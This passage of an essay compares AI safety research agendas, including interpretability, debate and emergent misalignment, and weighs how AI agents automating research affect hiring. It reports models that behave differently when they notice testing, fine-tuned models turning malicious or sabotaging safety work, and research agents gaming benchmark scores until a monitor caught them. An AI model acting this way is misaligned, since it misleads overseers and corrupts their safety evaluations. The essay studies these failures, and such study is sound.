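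In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study how they work. Nanda, who leads the team, had worked with Olah at Anthropic, so he was not a complete outsider. But the team had its own staff and models, and it soon reached its own conclusions.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team published a test of whether the method was useful. They wanted to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They trained two kinds of detector on 4,046 examples:

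- A linear probe, which adds up all the numbers in one layer of the model, each with its own weight.
- An autoencoder probe, which uses only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder.

They then tested both detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The linear probe did better, with a near-perfect AUC of 0.999. They had expected the autoencoder probe to do better, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Autoencoder probes with five or more features came close to the linear probe, but they lost more accuracy when the prompts changed.

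The autoencoders did help the team find one flaw in the training data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The team corrected this before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they use only a few concepts, which could be false even if the autoencoder were perfect. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but a member of the DeepMind team replied that the experiment was only one of several reasons for the change of mind. Other groups had found that autoencoders did poorly at steering models and at removing knowledge from them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Nanda, had also shown that the features an autoencoder finds are incomplete and that some of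 them break down into smaller ones, which cast doubt on the idea that autoencoders find a complete list of basic concepts.

DeepMind's team decided to give this research lower priority. Looking back, it thought it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether the method could do what people hoped. It had drifted towards what it could measure, spending much of 2024 comparing autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with few features, though nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful.

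At the end of November 2025 the team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging each project by a task on today's models that is connected to a concrete safety goal. His main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become better at noticing that it was being tested, so its 0% rate of misbehavior in safety tests was misleading. When Lindsey's team weakened the internal signal associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than a simpler method.

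Other researchers disagree about what to conclude. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the agenda is probably dead. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still hoping in April 2025 for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The article itself is sceptical and blames the lack of progress on a flawed basic assumption. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes nearly the opposite complaint about the pragmatists. It argues that requiring researchers to beat simpler methods on a benchmark favours work that scores well, even if it taught nobody how the model works.

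The agenda clearly passes the first half of the test. People outside Olah's group produced findings that changed what others worked on, although many of those findings were negative. It only partly passes the second half, because one of its largest teams has abandoned the original aim while others still pursue it. Researchers have adopted its tools more widely than its aim. Those studying emergent misalignment, for example, now use sparse autoencoders to look for the causes of bad behaviour.

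### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three were at OpenAI. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. A judge who can't answer the original question may still be able to check the one small step on which the debaters finally disagree. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

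The proposal gave a theoretical argument that a judge with limited time can, in principle, decide every problem in a class called PSPACE if two perfect debaters argue in front of her. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of problems whose answers she could check by reading a single proof. PSPACE includes, for example, the question of who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, however large the board. The proposal also reported a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program given only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

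Outsiders took up both parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) used a mathematical model of debate to examine when honesty is the winning strategy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), from New York University, people who had read a story argued about it before a judge who had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Perez's 2024 study of debates between language models had a similar result.

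Progress on the theory has depended much more on Irving. The original argument assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, an exponential such as 2⁵⁰ is about a quadrillion steps, while a polynomial such as 50² is 2,500.

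In 2020 Christiano and Beth Barnes described another difficulty, which was that a dishonest debater could build an argument so large that neither side could find the flaw in it, even though both knew there must be one. Irving and others published a possible solution in 2025. Irving also co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which adds to the theory.

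Irving was at OpenAI in 2018, at Google DeepMind in 2023 and at the UK's AI Security Institute by 2025, and much of the agenda's theoretical progress happened wherever he was. Because he took the agenda with him, his record is consistent with either his talent or the agenda's quality driving that progress. He also recruited collaborators who had no part in the original proposal, and some of the ideas were presumably theirs.

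The most recent work includes criticism. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used a language model to write debaters' speeches that varied in style of reasoning but kept the same facts and conclusions, so that judges' responses to presentation alone could be studied. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, also questions whether an honest debater can rely on winning.

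Debate has kept its original aim for eight years, and outsiders have produced most of its experimental evidence. It therefore passes the test of staying productive beyond its originators on experiments, but only weakly on theory, because many of the main theoretical advances have an originator among their authors.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It recommended crimes and praised dictators. Most of this behaviour disappeared when the team changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flaws alone were evidently not enough to cause it.

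The discovery of emergent misalignment seems to have been partly luck. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes it as an accident. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says that he knows of no theory that predicted it and that researchers in a small survey did not expect it. Still, someone had to notice that the result was strange and design the comparisons that made it convincing.

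Four months later, outside researchers at OpenAI published a replication and several extensions in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by rewarding a model for wrong answers without showing it any examples.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten of them controlled the misbehaviour particularly well. The strongest seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples also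 removed the problem in OpenAI's tests.

This changed what other people studied. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four other models. They found similar features, and strengthening a single one made up to 62% of answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they found many stories about villains and domination. The model may therefore have learned the malicious character from ordinary writing before anyone trained it on insecure code.

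Nadaf tested the same idea in a different way. While training a model on harmful material, he blocked a small part of its internal activity that he had linked to reckless and cautious personas. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. However, the blocked model did not learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so the method may work partly by preventing the model from learning what the material teaches.

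Other explanations remain possible. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) found that general misalignment fits the training data better than misalignment in a single area, and is also more stable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list several competing accounts and say that nobody can yet test them against one another, because each team used different models, data and training methods.

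Replications have also shown that the effect is less general than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and trained 12 open models twice each on the insecure code. Only two, both very large, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The misbehaviour usually appeared late in training, after a model had already learned to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping training early, while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned.

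How often the effect appears depends on how researchers measure it. The original team reported misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had selected, but 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. Many later studies copied the eight questions, which made the agenda easier to join but its results less reliable. Domingues and colleagues replaced them with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that two models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

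Several results raise doubts about what the usual tests detect:

- *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this area, trained a model on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences. By the usual criteria, 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned, about as many as other researchers had found after training on insecure code.
- In Nadaf's experiments on a mid-sized model, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, while the same code presented as teaching material produced them 4.5–8.0% of the time. This is the reverse of the original finding.
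- Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a misaligned model recovered after only 40 good examples and then seemed to resist being misaligned again. Much of this resistance vanished once they made the good examples as short as the bad ones.

None of this makes the original discovery false. Two independent groups have reproduced it in GPT-4o, and Evans describes a more realistic version by Anthropic, in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research. He adds that Anthropic later found some unintended misalignment in models it had trained, for its own testing, to answer every request, including harmful ones.

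Emergent misalignment passes both halves of the diffusion test more clearly than the other three agendas. People with no connection to Evans's group found new causes, proposed explanations and corrected mistakes, while still trying to understand how ordinary training can go wrong. But the agenda is less than two years old, so nobody knows whether it will stay productive once the easy experiments have been done.

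### Agent foundations at MIRI

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for something to have beliefs and goals and to act on them. MIRI's researchers thought nobody could reliably align a very capable AI without a better theory of this kind. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published a technical agenda that divided the subject into problems. One was how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out.

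Two years later Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a solution to part of that problem. Someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi should give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%. Logical induction assigns such probabilities and improves them over time. It treats them as prices in a betting market and guarantees that nobody with limited money and computing power can make unlimited profits by betting against them. The procedure is far too slow to use in practice, but the guarantee is a theorem that mathematicians can check without accepting MIRI's views on AI.

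The agenda spread slowly, even though it had written problems and at least one strong result. By McAleese's 2025 count, only a handful of people were still working on it at active groups. Newcomers had to learn a lot of mathematics and then judge which idealised problems were relevant to real AI systems, and they had no experiments that could quickly reveal their mistakes. In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing its research by default, which made it harder for outsiders to build on its work.

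MIRI, which no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, announced in January 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* regretted this change in the field's ambitions, arguing that MIRI, Christiano and a few others at least knew what it would feel like to make fundamental progress on understanding intelligence, and that younger researchers may give up on that goal without ever having known what such progress would feel like. Another reader replied that most progress comes from small steps, which can reduce risk substantially.

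Agent foundations has not passed the first half of the test. Wentworth, who was never on MIRI's staff, developed a related agenda on natural abstractions, and his work influenced some other theorists. But no outsider's finding has redirected agent foundations as the negative results on sparse autoencoders redirected mechanistic interpretability. Agent foundations does better than mechanistic interpretability on the second half, because its few remaining researchers have mostly kept to the original aim.

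### Why these histories are hard to interpret

The newcomers were often exceptionally able. Nanda's team produced some of the most influential results on sparse autoencoders, and Nanda also co-wrote Soligo et al.'s study of emergent misalignment. If the same few people do well on several agendas, their success on any one of them may reflect their talent rather than the agenda's quality. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment also relied on access to GPT-4o's internal activity, which few outsiders have.

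The best evidence that an agenda can make ordinary researchers productive would come from people without such advantages. Research on emergent misalignment provides some, since university groups and an independent researcher have contributed to it. But these are only the researchers who finished and published, and others may have tried the same experiments and found nothing worth reporting.

Good agendas also attract more people, and headcount alone can make an agenda look productive. Suppose 100 people work on one agenda and eight on another, and each person has a 5% chance of finding something that changes later work. The larger agenda is almost certain to produce at least one such finding, while the smaller one has a 34% chance. An observer would conclude that the larger agenda was better, even though a newcomer would do equally well on either. A fair comparison would use findings per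 person, but nobody has collected that data.

People may also join an agenda for poor reasons, such as its originator's fame. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, when commenting on the DeepMind team's change of aims, blamed the field's "genius worship" of Olah for keeping one approach dominant for years. Others might say people followed Olah because his work was good. An originator's fame could help an agenda spread at first and later keep people on it too long. Similarly, outsiders entered some medical subfields only after an eminent scientist had died.

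An agenda's failure to spread is just as ambiguous. If few people make progress on agent foundations, the agenda may be a bad one, or it may be a good one that requires years of preparation. If the originators keep making progress when newcomers cannot, the newcomers probably lack their judgement or training. If the originators stop too, either the agenda is poor or the problem is currently too hard for everyone. MIRI's change of course suggests one of these last two explanations, but the institute's stated reason was a lack of time, which would be a problem even for a sound agenda.

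Emergent misalignment also led to dozens of papers in under two years, partly because a single researcher can run the experiments on a published model. An agenda with experiments that are equally easy to run might spread just as fast even if it had no bearing on dangerous systems. So far, early stopping is one of the few results from these four histories that a developer could apply immediately.

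## How automated research changes what people contribute

AI agents, language models that can carry out long tasks on a computer, could make experiments in many other agendas as easy as they are for emergent misalignment. If agents write the code and run the experiments, skill at those tasks will matter less, and researchers will differ mainly in how well they choose problems and check results.

Suppose a typical project takes ten weeks, with eight spent on execution (coding and running experiments) and two on choosing what to do and checking the results. Now suppose agents cut execution to half a week for everyone.

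| Weeks per project | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Typical researcher | 10 | 2.5 |
| Researcher twice as fast at execution | 6 | 2.5 |
| Researcher twice as fast at choosing and checking | 9 | 1.5 |

Without agents, the fast coder finishes 67% more projects than the typical researcher, and the fast checker finishes 11% more. With agents, the fast coder no longer has an advantage, and the fast checker finishes 67% more projects than the typical researcher.

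Choosing projects well makes a larger absolute difference when agents let researchers complete more of them. If 40% of one researcher's projects turn out to be useful and only 20% of another's do, the first produces twice as many useful results with or without agents. But over 50 weeks, that researcher's lead is one useful result without agents and four with them.

Automating the execution of research can also make choosing projects less important. A researcher who can run 150 projects instead of one doesn't have to pick as carefully, because she can try them all and keep the best. She needs some way to tell which is best, so checking results becomes the scarce skill.

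### Smaller differences between people on the same agenda

In World A, where talent matters more than agendas, the variance of researcher effects is 1.5. Suppose 1.0 of this comes from execution and 0.5 from choosing experiments within an agenda and checking their results. If agents remove the differences in execution, one standard deviation of talent multiplies impact by 2.0 instead of 3.4. The multiplier for agenda quality stays at 1.6, but agendas' share of the variance rises from 11% to 20%. The top 1% of researchers account for about 11% of all impact instead of 20%.

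The researcher effect could recover if differences in judgement grew, but their standard deviation would have to rise by 73% to make up for the lost differences in execution. In the example above, the fast checker's advantage grew by more than 73%, but the careful chooser's stayed the same in proportion, so the net effect could go either way.

The benefit of choosing a good agenda counts as part of the agenda effect, unlike the benefit of choosing a good experiment. Automation could therefore make human judgement more valuable even while researcher effects, as economists would measure them, shrank.

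Agents could also raise the value of starting a good agenda. The originator in the earlier example contributed 48 units through ten followers. If agents did the work of another 90 followers, she would contribute 480. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to work on them, so agents may have plenty to do. But the gain could be smaller, because an originator can hand over only what she can describe, and agents might help somebody else find the same agenda sooner.

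### Ten failures with known benchmarks

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested how much of a researcher's work agents can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The report's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader.

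| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request disguised by a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or secret actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Saying, under pressure, something the model knows is false |
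| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it is inappropriate |
| Reward hacking | Satisfying a measure of the goal instead of the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing the answer |

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Other agents first surveyed the published research for them. Each of the five then repeated the same steps for up to 48 hours, or until its results stopped improving:

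1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and shared the result with the other agents.

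Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed. They took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another would score 20%, though the ordinary average is 42.5%. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

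The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents produced a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

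Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers' methods closed 20% on average. This compares the agents' best methods with average human ones. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed roughly 60–70% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Anthropic does not treat it as a direct comparison of people and agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, which a researcher might well have fixed on a second attempt. The agents also tried about 150 methods per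 failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would overstate that method's quality by about eight points.

The team also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, but human choices may still matter, because the agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try and every run began with the survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. In a single test without the survey, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

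The agents relied on choices that people had already made, including which failures to work on and how to measure success. The experiment is good evidence that agents can take over execution, but weaker evidence that they can choose methods, because they could score each method quickly and did not have to judge it beforehand.

### Two questions without a benchmark

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One paper studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that analyses tables is being given a different kind of data than before. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the language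 model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, although nine of the 11 team collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

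The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then dropped these hypotheses after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

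The benchmarks are the more likely reason one experiment succeeded and the other failed, since the main runs in both used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. With a reliable score, an agent can keep trying until something works. On an open question, it has to decide which failures are informative and when to give up, and a person who makes those decisions well can still contribute a great deal. If this is right, automation will first reduce how much the researcher matters on agendas where success is quick to measure.

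Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew an AI system had written the papers. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, but did not test Anthropic's strongest models.

### Checking what agents produce

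Agents that produce more research also make more mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Many alignment problems have no clear test of success, so agents may make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe.

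Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 results and 50 are wrong. A researcher who catches 90% of the errors lets 5 through, while one who catches 60% lets 20 through. Later research may build on those 20, so a modest difference in skill could have a large effect.

Chen and colleagues' agents sometimes cheated, but they were fairly easy to check. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same method to try to get a better score by chance. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often described what they were doing. An agent that made an honest mistake in an argument about future AI systems would not describe the mistake in its reasoning.

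### What research taste is worth

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI might automate AI research, treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one.

The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update gives three forecasters' estimates of how much more progress the best researchers make per experiment than the median researcher. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo both estimate 4 times, and Brendan Halstead estimates 4.35 times.

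These figures are mostly educated guesses. The Project says that only some of the numbers in its model are based on data and the rest on intuition. Lifland raised his estimate from 3.7 after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste. They also influenced Halstead, but Kokotajlo left his estimate unchanged. All three were thinking about research that makes AI more capable, and taste may matter more or less in safety research.

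If "the best" means the top one in a thousand, about three standard deviations above the median, a fourfold gap implies that each standard deviation of taste multiplies progress by about 1.6. That equals the talent multiplier in World B, where agendas matter more than people, and is close to what Sinatra and colleagues found for physicists' Q. So if agents took over execution and only taste remained, researchers would still differ, but agenda quality could easily matter more. Some of the taste advantage comes from choosing research directions, which would count as an agenda effect.

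Coding is still far from fully automated. Kokotajlo estimates that AI assistance roughly doubles programmers' speed at the leading companies. He expects the speedup to reach about 20x before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

### If AI systems also choose well

Human talent would matter much less if AI systems had good taste too. P-Zero's finished test, *TasteVal* (2026), gives some evidence that they are acquiring it. It gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks and measured how much computing power each needed for its experiments to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average cost per attempt was about a thirtieth of the experts'.

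This seems to conflict with the agents' poor judgement in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. But Opus 5.5 is a newer model, and *TasteVal* supplies both the problem and a score, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the model would do better on an open question. Some tasks also had only two human experts, and the better of the two may be far from the best in the field.

Models do less well when they have to choose before seeing any results. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to propose and rank small experiments that followed up seven recent papers on language processing. A separate system then attempted all 415 experiments. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' top-ranked experiments were better than random picks, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiments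 the models had proposed first.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the closest test to choosing a safety agenda. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals, and models had to predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. Other researchers' scores matched the preference 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

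The 77% figure overstates how good people are at this, because it covers only pairs in which a researcher strongly preferred one proposal after discussing it with a colleague. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and without selecting for confidence, which is close to chance. All the proposals came from a single language model, which may have made them hard to tell apart. Even so, if experienced researchers barely agree about which proposals are good, a funder will struggle to identify the researchers with the best taste, no matter how important taste becomes.

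In all of these experiments, people supplied the problem, the question or the papers to start from. None tested whether an AI system could propose a research agenda such as debate or mechanistic interpretability and give a sound reason to expect it to help.

If AI systems learned to choose experiments as well as the best people do, both the researcher and agenda effects would shrink. Any researcher with access to such a system could choose well, and weak agendas would lose their workers. In World B, removing both effects would leave only luck, and the top 1% would account for about 5% of all impact instead of 20%. Differences in resources might take their place. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. At those prices, an organisation with a large budget or an unreleased model could do far more research than a gifted person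 without either.

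## What each claim implies for hiring and mentoring

Even if AI agents take over most experiments, organisations will still have to choose whom to hire, decide how much freedom to give them and find mentors for them. The researcher claim and the agenda claim lead to different advice on each of these decisions.

### How selective to be

Suppose an organisation's selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with talent, which is about the best MATS managed when predicting mentors' ratings from applications. If the organisation hires the top 10% of a large pool, their average score is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Their average talent is only half as far above the mean, about 0.88 standard deviations, because the correlation is 0.5.

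One standard deviation of talent adds 1.22 to log impact in World A, where talent matters more than agendas, and 0.5 in World B, where agendas matter more. Selection therefore multiplies impact by:

- World A: e^(0.5 × 1.755 × 1.22) ≈ 2.9
- World B: e^(0.5 × 1.755 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6

These are ratios of geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few enormous results than ordinary averages are. Roughly speaking, a typical hire has 2.9 times the impact of a typical applicant in World A and 1.6 times in World B.

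| Share of applicants hired | Gain in World A | Gain in World B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 5.1 | 1.9 |

Being selective improves the average hire in both worlds, but it is wasteful if the organisation could have found room for more people. Even in World A, where talent matters more, extra places are worth more than extra applicants. Suppose the organisation now hires one applicant in ten. Attracting twice as many equally good applicants for the same places would raise the total impact of its hires by 20% in World A and 8% in World B. Doubling the number of places with the same applicants would raise it by 63% in World A and 83% in World B, provided that the organisation could supervise everyone as well as before.

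### When a better agenda beats a better hire

The same calculation applies to choosing an agenda. If an organisation judged agendas as accurately as it judges people and chose one from the top 10%, the gains would be reversed, at 1.6 in World A and 2.9 in World B.

In World A, selective hiring increases impact more than selective choice of agendas at this level of selectivity, even if the true quality of every agenda is known. Choosing from the top 10% of agendas gives a gain of a factor of 2.4, compared with 2.9 from imperfect hiring.

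In World B, choosing the agenda raises impact more than hiring does once the organisation's ratings of agendas correlate at about 0.2 with their true quality. But an organisation may have hundreds of applicants and only a few agendas that its staff could pursue. With four agendas, the highest-rated one scores about one standard deviation above the mean on average, and the correlation would have to reach about 0.35 for the choice of agenda to matter more. If the correlation were only 0.1, the figure for grant scores among the better medical proposals, choosing among four agendas would raise impact by 13%, compared with about 55% from hiring.

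An organisation can spend far longer judging an agenda than judging any one applicant, which is an advantage of choosing an agenda that these figures leave out. If it has twenty researchers on one agenda, it has to judge the agenda only once but each of the twenty people separately.

### What organisations say they need

Many organisations can't easily add places because they have too few people to supervise new hires. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor juniors, even where money was available. Organisations with this shortage hired only people who needed little supervision. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but faced internal limits on how many they could employ.

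This selectivity doesn't necessarily support the researcher claim. Organisations seem willing to wait for exceptional people, but an organisation in World B would be just as selective if its senior staff had no time to teach anyone.

The interviewees put most weight on having worked with a candidate or a recommendation from a trusted colleague. They disagreed about how to get more evidence of this kind. Some thought three months was too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people.

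The two proposals could be about equally valuable. In World A, watching people for longer would raise the impact of a typical hire by 54% if it improved the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7. Trying out five times as many people, and so hiring the top 2% instead of the top 10%, would raise it by 50% if the shorter trials kept the correlation at 0.5. In World B, both gains are just under 20%. Nobody has measured how accurate either kind of trial is.

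MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also has an interest in the report's conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. The report's findings on seniority, however, are consistent with a small count of vacancies. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had a senior title. Organisations fill many jobs without advertising them, so the count doesn't cover all their hiring needs.

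### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, connectors develop new agendas, and amplifiers manage people and projects. The types come from an earlier report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), for which yams, Jones and colleagues carried out 31 interviews in winter and spring 2024.

| Where the person would work | Most wanted in 2024 | Next |
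|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Hardly anyone wanted more connectors. Most small organisations had formed around one connector's idea and needed people to carry it out. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals on a few established directions to proposals on many new ones.

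Organisations still mostly wanted iterators in late 2025, but a majority of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. In 2024, interviewees' predictions had shown no consistent trend. The change is hard to interpret, partly because the 2024 report described connectors as people who link theory to experiments, while the later one describes them as people who create entirely new paradigms. yams and colleagues also listed Chris Olah as an iterator, although he started one of the field's largest agendas. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman said that nobody had formally checked.

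The demand for iterators fits the agenda claim fairly well. yams and colleagues told a reader that many interviewees wanted something like fifty iterators, ten amplifiers and one or two connectors, and guessed that each agenda could absorb more than a hundred iterators if it had enough managers and money. They came close to stating the agenda claim themselves when they compared AI safety to physics just after relativity, a time when second-rate physicists could do first-rate work, according to a remark they attribute to Paul Dirac.

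Organisations advertise the roles they want to fill, which may not be the roles that would reduce the most risk. One reader compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need with asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Someone with a new agenda may have to start a new organisation. Interviews with existing employers miss organisations that haven't been founded yet, so they tend to understate the value of people who start new agendas, whichever claim is true.

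### An existing project or a free hand

In World A, it makes sense to hire an exceptional person and let her choose her own work. If she picks an agenda half a standard deviation worse than the employer's, she loses only about 22% of her impact, and she may easily make up for that by choosing work that suits her.

In World B, the same mistake would reduce her impact by 46%. This seems to favour hiring people for existing projects, but she might choose a better agenda than her employer would. If hers were half a standard deviation better, she would have 1.8 times the impact. So if the agenda claim is true, the choice of agenda matters more, but that doesn't settle who should make it. Baig and colleagues found that experienced safety researchers barely agreed about proposals before discussing them, so an employer has little reason to assume that its own judgement is better.

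An employer can more easily justify letting people with a long record choose their own research, since it has more evidence of how well they choose. In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a Residency that supports up to 30 experienced researchers a year, for 6 to 24 months each, and gives them a high degree of independence. One of its tracks is only for people founding a new agenda or organisation. Newcomers usually join a mentor's agenda through the MATS fellowship.

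### How MATS chose its mentors

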